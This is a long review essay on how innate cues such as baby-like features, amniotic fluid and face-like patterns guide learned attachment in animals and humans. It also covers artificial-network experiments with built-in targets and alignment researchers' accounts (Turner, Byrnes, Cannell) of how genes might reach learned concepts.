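*Selective attenuation of neural responses to own infant's face in early motherhood* (Vuoriainen, Astikainen and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect in mothers. The researchers showed 16 first-time mothers the faces of their own infant, an unfamiliar infant and an unfamiliar woman, and the early orbitofrontal response did not clearly differ between the three. Most participants in the earlier study were childless, and they saw happy and sad faces as well as neutral ones, while the mothers saw only neutral faces, 100 times each. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and both studies were small. The fast response is still a promising candidate for an inborn cue detector, but it isn't well established.

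### Puppies, kittens and cars

Lorenz thought that animals and dolls could trigger the same feelings as babies, and later experiments support this. Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013), in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, relied on the way that looking at one kind of face for a while changes how the next face appears. After looking at less cute babies, 24 students rated the cuteness of a set of infant faces at an average of 4.03 out of 6, compared with 3.29 after looking at cute babies. Another 24 students, who looked at puppies instead, rated the same infant faces 3.36 after less cute puppies and 3.21 after cute ones. The effect of puppies was only about a fifth as large, but there should have been no effect if the brain judged puppies and babies entirely separately.

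People also respond to baby-like features in drawings and objects. Simple line drawings of baby-like heads are enough to affect ratings of cuteness. *Isn't It Cute* reports that 57 people responded more positively to car fronts altered to have baby-like proportions, such as larger headlights.

People seem to respond to the features of human babies in particular. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) altered pictures of people, dogs and cats in the same way, and children aged three to six looked longer at the babyish versions of all three. Kawaguchi and Waller point out that the kittens in the original photographs had slightly smaller eyes for their face width than the adult cats, so enlarging a kitten's eyes makes it look more like a human baby and less like a real kitten.

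A cue this broad leads people to spend time and money on pets, which does little harm to their children. The cue fails more seriously when a baby lacks some of the expected features. Hahn, Riedelsheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of cleft lip on visual scanning and neural processing*, found that adults gave less early attention to the eyes of infants with a cleft lip or palate. Kawaguchi and Waller also cite a study in which mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive infants did more routine care. That study was correlational, but it suggests that appearance can affect how a mother treats a baby even when she knows it is hers.

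Whether any of this is inborn remains open. Preschool children judge cuteness much as adults do, but they have already seen plenty of babies, toys and cartoons, so they may have learned to. Babies of three and six months look longer at adults than at other babies. Studies disagree about when children start to prefer pictures of infants to pictures of adults. One found the preference at seven to ten years old, and another found it only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. All the women whom Glocker and colleagues scanned had looked after children or had a younger sibling, so experience may have shaped their responses.

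### What newborns look for

The evidence for an inborn cue is stronger in infants than in parents. Newborns look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at other arrangements. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, reports that this preference appears within minutes of birth, and possibly in the womb. Chicks share the preference, as do newly hatched tortoises that have never seen a face.

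Mark Johnson, who had worked on imprinting in chicks, and John Morton explained this with a two-part model like the one for chicks. The inborn detector, Conspec, lies below the cortex and responds to the rough layout of a face. *Face processing in animal models* describes the features Conspec is thought to need: an oval outline, more detail in the upper half and dark features on a lighter background. The learning system, Conlern, is in the cortex and gradually learns to recognise individuals.

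Some researchers doubt that the detector is for faces. Newborns also prefer other patterns with more in the top half, such as an upside-down triangle, so they might have a general preference for top-heavy patterns, which include faces. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months babies have lost the preference for top-heavy patterns but still prefer faces, probably because of what they have seen.

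This dispute matters less than it might seem for explaining how an inborn bias finds a learned target, because either kind of bias would make the baby look at its caregivers. Newborns already prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, so they must start learning individual faces very early.

### What pregnancy does to the brain

In 2017 Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues compared scans of women before and after a first pregnancy and found that their grey matter, the tissue containing most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, had shrunk in several regions. Other studies have since found similar reductions. According to *Examining dynamic changes in prefrontal connectivity and internalizing symptoms*, women scanned over the same period without becoming pregnant do not show them. *The effects of a second pregnancy on women's brain structure and function* (2026) notes that the changes partly reverse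 after birth, but researchers have still detected them six years later.

*Neuroanatomical changes observed over the course of a human pregnancy* reports on one woman scanned repeatedly from before conception to two years after birth. *Pandora's Box* says she was 38 and was scanned 26 times. Her grey matter decreased across most of the brain as the pregnancy went on. Repeated scans can show the timing of this change in detail, which two scans cannot, but data from one woman cannot show how typical that timing is.

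The 2025 review *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* summarises a larger study by Servin-Barthet and colleagues, which followed 127 women through a first pregnancy. Grey matter fell during pregnancy and partly recovered in the six months after birth, and these changes tracked the women's oestrogen levels. Neither of the two comparison groups, 32 women with no plans to have children and 20 women whose female partners were pregnant, showed the same pattern. The second group also became parents, so pregnancy rather than parenthood probably causes the dip.

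Grey matter also changes in fathers, but at a different time. *The paternal brain*, published in 2026, found that it decreased over the 24 weeks after birth, mostly in the first six. Mothers' grey matter is recovering during these months, so the two changes may have different causes. None of these studies shows that losing grey matter improves parenting.

### Birth hormones or time spent caring?

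The best evidence that human care does not require pregnancy and birth comes from adoption. *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period*, a 2018 review, notes that adoptive parents become attached to their children without hormonal preparation. It also reports that foster mothers' oxytocin levels, like those of biological mothers, are related to how they care for the child and how their brains respond to it. *Increased activation in the bilateral anterior insulae in response to others* cites studies in which adoptive and biological mothers showed similar attention and emotional reactions. Adoptive parents are a poor guide to how easily the average person would bond with a child, because they have all chosen to raise one and have usually gone to some trouble to do so.

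Researchers can look at the effect of caring itself by studying fathers. In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014) studied 89 first-time parents. They compared mothers who were the main caregivers, the fathers who helped them, and gay fathers who were the main caregivers in families without a mother. The researchers scanned the parents' brains while they watched videos of themselves with their infants.

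The amygdala responded as strongly in the gay fathers as in the mothers, and more strongly than in the fathers who were secondary caregivers. Like the other fathers, the gay fathers also had a strong response in the superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people interpret what others are doing. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had more closely linked activity in the two regions. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* reports no difference between biological and adoptive gay fathers in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity.

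One scan per father cannot show that caring for a baby changes a man's brain, because men whose brains already responded strongly to infants might choose to do more of the care. Few researchers have repeated the design, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*.

A 2025 study, *My Baby Versus the World*, scanned 32 first-time fathers in Los Angeles. Men who reported a closer bond and less stress had stronger brain responses to their own infant. However, PsyPost's *First time fathers show distinct brain responses to their own babies* reports that the responses were unrelated to the time a man spent as the main caregiver. Abraham and colleagues linked caregiving to the connection between two brain regions, not to the strength of a response, so the findings do not directly conflict. The Los Angeles fathers also all lived with the baby's mother, so the amount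 of care they gave may have varied too little to reveal a link. Still, the evidence that time spent caring matters comes mainly from one study.

Birth hormones do not guarantee love either. Røseth, Bongaardt and colleagues (2018), in *New mothers' struggles to love their child*, report that most mothers feel affection within a week of birth, but some still struggle many months later. *Associations of postpartum mother-infant bonding with maternal childhood maltreatment* reports that 7 to 11% of women in the general population have disturbed bonding.

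In the 1970s the paediatricians Marshall Klaus and John Kennell suggested that human mothers have a sensitive period in the first hours and days after birth. *Defining Attachment and Bonding* describes their 1972 study, in which mothers who had extra contact with their newborns later behaved more protectively. Early contact may well help, but a strict window like the ewe's could not account for parents who bond with a child they first meet at several months old, or for mothers whose affection develops late. Hormones probably make bonding faster or more likely in humans, but repeated contact can produce it without them.

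### From any baby to one baby

Lorenz's features can make a person want to care for a baby, but parents can't use them to identify their own. Parents have to learn which baby is theirs, and their brains respond differently once they have. Vuoriainen and colleagues studied mothers whose infants were about seven months old at the first session. The mothers' fusiform gyrus responded more to their own infant's face than to an unfamiliar infant's, starting about a quarter of a second after the face appeared. Foster mothers also respond more to their foster child than to an unfamiliar infant, in some cases within two months of the child's arrival, so the stronger response doesn't depend on having given birth.

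Researchers are less sure where in the brain the preference lies. In *The Neural Basis of Maternal Bonding*, Wan, Downey and colleagues (2014) scanned 20 mothers, partly because earlier studies had disagreed about the key areas. In the Los Angeles fathers, several areas responded more to their own infant than to an unfamiliar one, but only the precuneus responded differently to the infant and the father's partner. Much of what these scans detect may therefore be a response to someone familiar and loved, whatever their age.

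A drive attached to a known individual can outlast the cue that first aroused it. Parents go on caring for their children after the round cheeks and high foreheads are gone. The attachment can also outlast the extra brain response. Six months after the first session, the mothers' fusiform response to their own infant's face had fallen to about the level for other faces, yet they rated the face as positively as before. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers used the same photograph both times, and it was out of date by the second session.

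Unlike ewes, people can be devoted to one child and still find other babies appealing. Recognition does not create attachment by itself, since a mother who struggles to love her newborn usually knows which baby is hers.

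## Artificial networks given an inborn target

Researchers can't rewire a baby to test why it prefers faces, but they can decide exactly what an artificial neural network starts with. The network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The weights usually start random, so two networks trained on the same examples may use different units for the same thing. This makes it hard to build in a response to something the network has yet to learn, because the designer doesn't know in advance which units will represent it. Genetically encoding a response to a learned target poses much the same problem.

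### Storing a detector in a small genome

If the target always reaches the network in the same form, the designer can build the detector in advance. Shuvaev and colleagues did this with a large network that performs a task and a much smaller "genomic" network that generates the large one's weights. Each unit in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the chemical markers on a neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

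The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network was too small to store every weight, so it produced an approximation, which became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, the small network could generate a large network that identified most digits correctly before that network had any training.

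| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on each task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on the digits fell to chance, so the genome had stored a pattern of connections, not just a suitable range of weights. The method also worked for actions, and a network compressed 3,570-fold played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start.

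The procedure copies what each large network has learned back into the genome, so it is not a realistic model of evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that ordinary natural selection would have a similar effect, but more slowly.

A more important limit for the problem of learned targets is that the labels of the input units encode positions in the image, so scrambling the pixels would make the stored detector useless. The genome for digits also slightly slowed a network's learning when the task was to recognise clothing. Shuvaev and colleagues thus compressed something more like an inborn cue detector than a drive that can find a learned concept.

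Other researchers have tried different kinds of genome. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass in which the genome specified only the probability of a connection between one cell type and another, which is closer to a real wiring rule. An evolutionary search over these probabilities produced networks with an inborn ability to control movement. *Double-Scoring* (2026) proposes a genome that sets only the range of each layer's starting weights.

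In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small network to generate the connections between the modules of a memory network. The number of values they had to train hardly grew as the task became harder, whereas training the connections directly required more values with each increase in difficulty. The memory network still had to learn its output connections.

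### Training a face detector before birth

A genome could also store patterns for training a detector. During REM sleep, waves of activity travel from the brainstem to the visual areas, and embryos spend much of their time in what appears to be REM sleep. In *Learning Innate Face Preferences*, Bednar and Miikkulainen (2003) proposed that these waves contain simple face-like patterns, which train the visual cortex before the baby has seen anything.

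They tested this in a simulation with two cortical areas. The first area received 10,000 images of blurred discs and developed units that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in an animal's visual cortex do. The second then received 10,000 images containing groups of three dots arranged like two eyes above a mouth. The network had no labels and only strengthened connections between units that were active together.

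After this training, the second area responded to 137 of 150 photographs of faces (91%) and to 15 of 348 presentations of natural scenes (4.3%). This comparison overstates the model's ability to distinguish faces, because the faces were all photographed at the same distance against blank backgrounds. The model also matched newborns' preferences among simple drawings wherever newborns had shown a clear preference. This match is weaker evidence for the model because the choice of three dots was based on earlier experiments on newborns.

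Johnson and Morton's Conspec is a fixed detector below the cortex, whereas in Bednar and Miikkulainen's model only the pattern generator is fixed, and the cortex it trains can go on to learn from real faces. The genome also doesn't have to specify the face area's connections, which depend on where each edge detector happens to develop. Because most of that area comes to respond to faces, an inborn drive could be connected to it in advance, but this would direct the drive only at faces in general, not at a particular person's face.

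The main gap in the evidence is that Bednar and Miikkulainen had no measurements of the spatial pattern of these sleep waves, so the three dots are a guess. If the idea is right, a preference for faces should exist before birth. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that one study reported such a preference in human foetuses, but that other researchers have questioned its methods.

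More recent models use retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. In *ReWaRD*, Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2023) found that training on simulated waves improved a network's later performance about as much as a leading conventional method of early training. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023) also reports that networks trained on this activity recognized images better than random controls.

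Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves. The early layers came to respond to edges and the later ones to shapes. These studies have a firmer biological basis, because retinal waves are well documented. They show how a visual system could acquire general skills before birth, but they don't explain how it could acquire a particular target.

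### A simple cue that teaches a system to find hands

The training examples can also come from the outside world, if an inborn cue picks them out. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) applied this idea to hands. Babies learn to recognise hands early, even though hands change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene.

Their cue is a "mover event", in which something moving makes a stationary thing move or change. The program divides a video into small squares and looks for one where the following happens:

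1. The square stays still for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters it and leaves again within a second.
3. The square is still for another two seconds but looks different from before.

A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence. The program can detect it without recognising either the hand or the cup.

Ullman and colleagues ran the program on about an hour of video of people moving around and handling objects. About 65% of the image regions it picked out contained hands, compared with 17% of those picked out by motion alone and less than 2% for each of three general methods for finding interesting parts of an image.

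A standard learning program trained on the mover regions was right in 97% of its detections, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly ones grasping objects. To find more, the system tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds, collecting examples of other hand shapes. It also learned where hands tend to be in relation to the face and the rest of the body. It used hands found by shape to learn new body positions, and hands found by position to learn new shapes. After three rounds, it performed nearly as well as a version trained on hands that people had marked.

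A system can also learn to follow another person's gaze from mover events, because people usually look at an object as they reach for it. At the start of each event, the program stored an image of the person's face with the direction from the face to the event. It then used the ten most similar stored faces to estimate where a new person was looking. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers on 807 images, after the researchers had removed 80 on which the face detector or both observers failed. The model learns about gaze directly from mover events, although Asterisk's essay says it does so from the hands it has learned to recognize.

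As we would expect of a proxy, the cue also picked out things other than hands, which made up about a third of the regions it selected. The system would learn to recognise anything else that regularly moved objects. Ullman and colleagues predict that if young monkeys watched a mechanical device moving objects, brain regions that represent hands might come to represent the device too. This would resemble a gosling following Lorenz's boots.

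Studies of infants are compatible with the model but do not test it directly. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that researchers have not found gaze following in newborns, so babies may well learn it. According to *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, one-year-olds and their parents can coordinate their attention by watching hands rather than eyes. The model starts with a ready-made face detector, and Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that babies might learn to notice mover events rather than be born able to do so.

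### Finding a word in an unknown alphabet

Three dots and mover events both require knowing something about how the target will look. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) asked whether a designer could specify a target without knowing this. They were inspired by a beaver that was raised indoors from infancy and built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught.

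In their experiment, a network receives a stream of about two million pictures. Each shows one handwritten letter, and together they spell out text from English Wikipedia with the spaces and punctuation removed. The network isn't told which letter a picture shows, or even whether two pictures show the same letter. The researchers scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, so knowledge of shapes doesn't help. The network must learn to detect the word "fnord", a made-up word that characters in the *Illuminatus!* novels innately fear. In a second version, photographs replace the letters, with apples for *a*, beds for *f* and so on.

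The network has to learn which pictures belong together and which letter they represent at the same time, because it can't reliably sort the pictures into 26 groups first. If it could, matching the groups to letters would be like solving a simple cipher. But an *a* can look more like an *o* than one person's *z* looks like another's. A standard sorting method got only 29% of the handwritten letters right, even when the researchers matched its groups to letters in the best possible way.

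The designer supplies a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. After *t*, for example, the next letter is *h* about 14% of the time. The table contains nothing about what letters look like.

### How the table trains the network

The part of the system that learns, called the encoder, looks at a picture and gives a probability for each letter. Training lowers a number called the loss, which here measures how badly two estimates of the same letter agree. One estimate, *e*, is the encoder's own, based on the picture. The other, *d*, comes from applying the table to the encoder's estimate for the previous picture:

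*d*(next letter is *y*) = sum over all letters *x* of *e*(previous letter is *x*) × *P*(*y* follows *x*)

An invented language with three letters shows how this works.

| Current letter | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the encoder gives the first picture a 0.9 probability of being A and a 0.1 probability of being C. The probability that the next letter is B is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the encoder identifies the second picture as B, the two estimates agree well.

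Rewarding agreement alone would not work, because the encoder could call every picture C. The table gives C a 0.5 probability of following C, so the average penalty (the negative natural logarithm of the agreement) would be 0.69. An encoder that named every letter correctly would do worse, at 0.84, because real text contains some unlikely pairs. Pickett and colleagues avoid this by dividing by how much the encoder uses each letter overall:

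loss = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *d*<sub>*i,j*</sub> *e*<sub>*i,j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sub>*k,j*</sub> ]

Here *i* and *k* each run over the *N* pictures that the encoder is meant to identify, and *j* runs over the letters. The expression in square brackets is the chance of getting picture *i* back if we draw a letter at random from the table's estimate for picture *i*, then draw a picture from those the encoder assigns to that letter. If the encoder assigns every picture to C, this chance is tiny.

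With 30 pairs of letters in the table's proportions, calling everything C now gives a loss of 4.09. If the encoder sorts the pictures perfectly, the loss depends on which names it gives the three groups.

| Names given to the real A, B and C | Loss |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 3.14 |
| B, A, C | 3.47 |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 3.67 |
| A, C, B or C, B, A | 3.99 |

The correct names give the lowest loss even though all three letters are equally common in this language, so counting single letters could not have distinguished them. English has the same problem, since *l* and *h* each make up about 3.67% of the letters in the Wikipedia text. An encoder that swapped the two would still match the frequencies of single letters but not of letter pairs, because *h* follows *t* far more often than *l* does.

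### How well it works

The researchers tested the detector on new pictures, in which half of the sequences were "fnord". They also tested how well the encoder recognised single letters.

| What the training used | "Fnord" in handwriting | "Fnord" in photographs | Single handwritten letters | Single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | over 99% | 85% | 82% | about 23% |
| Single-letter frequencies | 64% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
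| Correct labels | not tested | not tested | 82% | 33% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

On handwriting, the table of letter pairs worked as well as giving the encoder the correct labels, so the remaining errors probably come from the encoder's small size and the scrambled pixels. On photographs, labels helped considerably, but the encoder was still usually wrong. It could detect "fnord" fairly well anyway because evidence from five pictures adds up. The method also worked for 2,000 other target words, averaging 99% accuracy on handwriting and 84% on photographs. Longer words were generally easier to detect.

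The detector also needs inborn knowledge of how often the target appears. Pickett and colleagues used this frequency to set how strong the evidence must be before the detector responds. Rare targets would be a harder test. If "fnord" made up one in a million sequences, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real target. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might miss some targets.

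Training was also unreliable. Most runs got stuck with some letters wrongly named, so the researchers trained 64 encoders from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. They suspect that runs get stuck because there are so many possible ways to assign names, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> for 26 letters. Correcting a swap between two letters means changing both, and changing only one may increase the loss. Choosing the best of 64 encoders requires no labels, but an animal couldn't use this method because it has only one brain to train.

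The method assumes that the relations in the table stay the same between design and use. A new style of handwriting should not matter, because the network learns the shapes afresh, but a new language would make the table misleading. Pickett and colleagues took both the table and the training text from English Wikipedia, and did not test how much the two can differ before the method fails.

### From letters to larger concepts

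The fnord experiment shows that a designer can specify a target without knowing how it will look or which units will come to represent it. Pickett and colleagues suggest that a human drive for social acceptance might be inborn in a similar way, but they did not compare their network with any brain, so the experiment is not evidence that brains do this. Their system also only detects its target. To give it a drive, they would have to attach a reward to the detector, which they leave for later work.

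Larger concepts would need a different kind of table. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a table of word pairs would have 900 million entries. Pickett and colleagues suggest using a trained language model instead, but their loss would need changes to work with one.

A system might also attach a concept to the wrong thing. The 2025 conference version of *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* considers a robot that has an inborn drive to pick up trash and learns to treat a dog as trash. Although they have not tested this, the researchers expect a large enough web of relations to prevent the mistake, because the robot would then have nothing sensible to match with "leash" or "tail".

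Experiments on networks that have already learned a great deal give the idea some support. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched categories in image networks to categories in language networks without any captioned images, using only similarities within each network, such as "cat" being closer to "dog" than to "airplane". This often worked, but accuracy varied greatly with the choice of categories. The task was easier in one respect than the one Pickett and colleagues' encoder faced, because the researchers first averaged many examples of each category, whereas the encoder had to learn which pictures belonged together.

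A concept such as human welfare would be much harder to specify. The designer would have to describe relations between it and other concepts that hold even in situations nobody had foreseen. Welfare is also closely associated with other things, such as people saying they are well. Letter pairs can distinguish *l* from *h* because different letters tend to come before them, but if welfare and people's reports of it nearly always occurred together, a table of relations would do little to distinguish them.

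## What the cases share, and five accounts of how genes reach a learned concept

| Case | Inborn cue | Teaching signal | Sensitive period | What is learned | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female mice and pup cries | Typical rhythm of a cry | Oxytocin in the auditory cortex | None known in adults | A category: a wider range of cries | Tuning shifts to artificial cries |
| Pups as a reward for mice and rats | Contact with a pup | Dopamine | None known | Anything that predicts a pup, such as a door | Preferring a place associated with cocaine |
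| Male mice switching from attack to care | Chemical signals from pups, time since mating | None needed | Care ends 50 to 60 days after mating | Nothing, in most strains | Sparing another male's pups |
| Ewes | Amniotic fluid | Noradrenaline in the olfactory bulb | About 12 hours after birth | An individual: one lamb's smell | Adopting an orphan covered in birth fluids |
| Chicks and goslings | Head and neck of a fowl, animal-like motion | Unknown, but depends on noradrenaline | First day or two | An individual: the parent | Following boots or a red box |
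| Reed warblers | Unknown | Unknown | Probably the first breeding attempt | A category: their own eggs | Accepting a cuckoo's egg |
| American coots | Hatching first | Unknown | Start of hatching, every year | A category: chicks of their own family | Driving off their own chicks |
| Human parents | Baby-like features, possibly inborn | Unknown | No strict one | An individual: their own child | Responding to pets and cars |
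| Program that learns hands | A moving thing changes a still one | Examples picked out by the cue | None | A category: hands | Learning a machine that moves objects (predicted) |
| Network that learns letters | Table of letter pairs | Disagreement between two estimates | None | A category: each letter, then one word | Getting stuck with letters wrongly named |

The biggest difference between the cases is whether the animal learns a category or an individual. A mouse learning what pups sound like hears many cries from many pups, so a few misleading examples do little harm. A ewe learns one lamb in a few hours, so a mistake directs her whole attachment to the wrong lamb. Her inborn cue, amniotic fluid, cannot prevent this because it marks a lamb as newborn but not as hers.

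Learning an individual, unlike learning a category, also requires an animal to stop accepting others that present the same cue. Once a ewe knows her lamb, she has to stop accepting every wet newborn, so either the cue must stop affecting her or the lamb's learned smell must override it. A female mouse that cares for any pup can keep using the same cues for life.

Researchers have not traced the complete route in any of these animals, from the inborn cue through the learned pattern to the cells that drive care. People who work on AI or write about it have proposed five accounts to fill this gap, mostly in online essays and discussions. Nobody designed the experiments on parental care to test these accounts.

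### Turner: genes set simple rewards

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot address learned concepts. Suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees, and its reward could in principle depend on how many trees it believes there are. But before training, the engineer does not know which parts of the network will encode that belief, so cannot write a program to read it. Turner thinks the same problem keeps genes from addressing concepts such as death, family and status, which form in different cells in each person.

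Genes can connect a circuit to the senses because the cells of the retina lie in predictable places. Such a circuit could detect something like a cute face and produce a reward. Turner thinks the inborn basis of human values consists of simple circuits like this and the brain's general learning rules. Love of family could then grow from many small rewards that people get in their family's company. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the idea, adds that a fear of death need not be inborn, since anyone who wants other things can work out that dying would stop them from getting those things.

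Turner's argument leads to a three-way choice, in which at least one of these must be true:

1. Genes do reach learned concepts, by a method that engineers could also use.
2. Genes reach them by a method that engineers cannot copy for AI.
3. Genes cannot directly reach most of the concepts that people care about.

Turner favours the third account. During 2022, Turner's estimate of the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events moved between 3% and 8%. It fell partly because of an old criticism of Lorenz, who considered chicks' pecking innate even though it builds on movements the embryo makes in the egg. This criticism is weak support because it shows that inborn behaviour has a developmental history, but not that development can't connect a drive to a concept.

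A stronger objection is that genes don't need to specify where a concept will form. They could supply a few rough constraints, and the brain could then connect the drive to whichever cells fit them best. For death, the constraints could be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner replies that such schemes seem plausible but would mostly fail in practice. Several of these constraints also rely on concepts the brain has to learn. But the letter network found its target from a table of relations alone, so the problem can be solved in at least some cases.

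Much of the disagreement is over the word "directly". Turner accepts that a simple detector can cause a gosling to imprint on its mother, but does not count this as genes reaching a learned concept, because the detector responds only to what the gosling sees. The other accounts mostly describe what happens after such a detector fires.

### Byrnes: inborn reactions train predictors

Steve Byrnes agrees that genes cannot specify which cells will represent a spider or a friend. His proposal, set out most fully in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is that the brain contains circuits that learn to predict inborn reactions. He places most of them in the amygdala and parts of the striatum and septum. Each predictor has three kinds of connection:

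- **Inputs** from many cells in the cortex, whose meaning depends on experience.
- **An output** to particular cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem.
- **A teaching signal** that reports whether those cells have just produced their reaction.

Genes can specify the output and the teaching signal because both connect places that exist before learning. Experience then determines which inputs matter.

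Fear of spiders would begin when an inborn detector in the brainstem responds to something small skittering past, and the person becomes tense. The predictor strengthens its connections from cells that were active at the time, including those that represent spiders. Later, when someone says there is a spider behind the chair, the predictor fires and makes the person tense, even though the detector has not responded.

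But many other cells are active when a spider appears. If the person was daydreaming about a singer, the predictor might learn to respond to the singer. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by pulling attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream. The predictor also learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* applies the theory to imprinting. In this account, a crude visual detector trains a "mommy" predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then training stops for good. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and says he does not know the imprinting literature well. The real cutoff is less sharp, since seeing another object the next day can weaken the preference of chicks trained for only 15 minutes.

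To explain social feelings, Byrnes adds that thinking about someone else being punched activates some of the same cells as thinking about being punched oneself, so a predictor for cringing fires weakly. The hypothalamus could combine this signal with evidence that another person is present, and so respond to what that person seems to feel. Byrnes is much less confident about the specific social drives he bases on this mechanism than about the predictors.

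Asterisk gives two findings that fit the theory. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if these regions contain many specialised inborn circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This looks like a set of predictors, each with its own teaching signal. Neither finding shows that mammals attach drives to concepts in this way.

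### How a crude cue can teach the right concept or the wrong one

A predictor can become more accurate than the detector that trains it. This could happen in a chick with an inborn detector for large moving things.

| What the chick sees | Moments | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Its mother walking | 40 | Fires |
| Its mother sitting still | 10 | Silent |
| A branch swaying | 5 | Fires |
| None of these | 45 | Silent |

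As a detector of the mother, it is wrong in 15 of the 100 moments. Now suppose the chick's brain has formed a pattern of activity that represents its mother, and this pattern is the predictor's only input.

The predictor learns by the same rule as a reward prediction, with the detector in place of the reward. The detector counts as 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting prediction of 0, the prediction for the mother averages 0.52 after ten moments with her. It settles around 0.8 when she is present and around 0.1 when she is absent, because the detector fires in 40 of the 50 moments with her and 5 of the 50 without her.

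If the chick approaches whenever the prediction is above 0.5, it will approach its mother even when she sits still, and it will ignore the branch. The predictor is right in all 100 moments.

This works only because the predictor receives no input about what causes the detector's mistakes. If it also received a pattern for "large moving thing", relying on that pattern would reduce its average squared error from 0.125 to zero. It would then copy the detector exactly, and the chick would approach the branch and ignore its mother when she sat still. More training would not help, because the predictor is trained to match the detector rather than to find the mother.

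A frequent companion can also mislead the predictor. Suppose a farm dog is there in 38 of the 40 moments when the mother walks and in 2 of the 10 when she sits still, but never without her. The detector fires in 95% of the moments when both are present but in only 20% of those when the mother is alone. A predictor that adds up the evidence from each animal would learn these values:

| Who is present | Prediction |
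|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Mother alone | 0.2 |
| Mother and dog | 0.95 |
| Dog alone | 0.85 |

The chick would follow the dog and ignore its mother when she was alone. Directing attention to what the chick sees would not prevent this, because the dog is in plain view.

The hand-learning program is an example of a learner surpassing its cue, since a much larger share of the program's detections than of the cue's were hands. The cue's mistakes probably had too little in common for the program to learn them too.

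### Cannell: the learned circuit replaces the detector

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, calls his account "correlation-guided proxy matching". *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, by Byrnes, quotes his definition. When evolution added powerful learning areas to the brain, it kept the older circuits, which contain simple versions of concepts that the newer areas will learn in detail. At a critical stage of learning, the simple circuit and its detailed counterpart tend to fire together. The brain uses this correlation to find the detailed circuit and connect it to the drive, and the detailed circuit then takes over from the simple one.

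The account's main strength is that the genes have to specify very little. A detector for a chick's mother only has to pick her out from the few things a chick normally sees in its first days, not from everything it will meet in its life. Cannell applies the same idea to sexual attraction, with simple detectors for human shape and symmetry leading the brain to a much more detailed learned concept.

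Byrnes broadly agrees, and in a discussion under *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* he restates proxy matching in terms of his own predictors. The superior colliculus provides the crude signal and trains part of the amygdala, which receives detailed visual information from the cortex. The crude signal and the amygdala's output both reach the cells that produce the inborn reaction. Byrnes leaves open whether the crude signal loses influence as the animal gets older, while Cannell thinks it must, because the learned circuit is more accurate.

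Byrnes also argues that the detector and the learner should be in different places. He believes visual signals are partly scrambled before they reach the amygdala. A learning circuit can cope with this, but a fixed detector could not, just as the compressed digit network would fail if someone scrambled its pixels.

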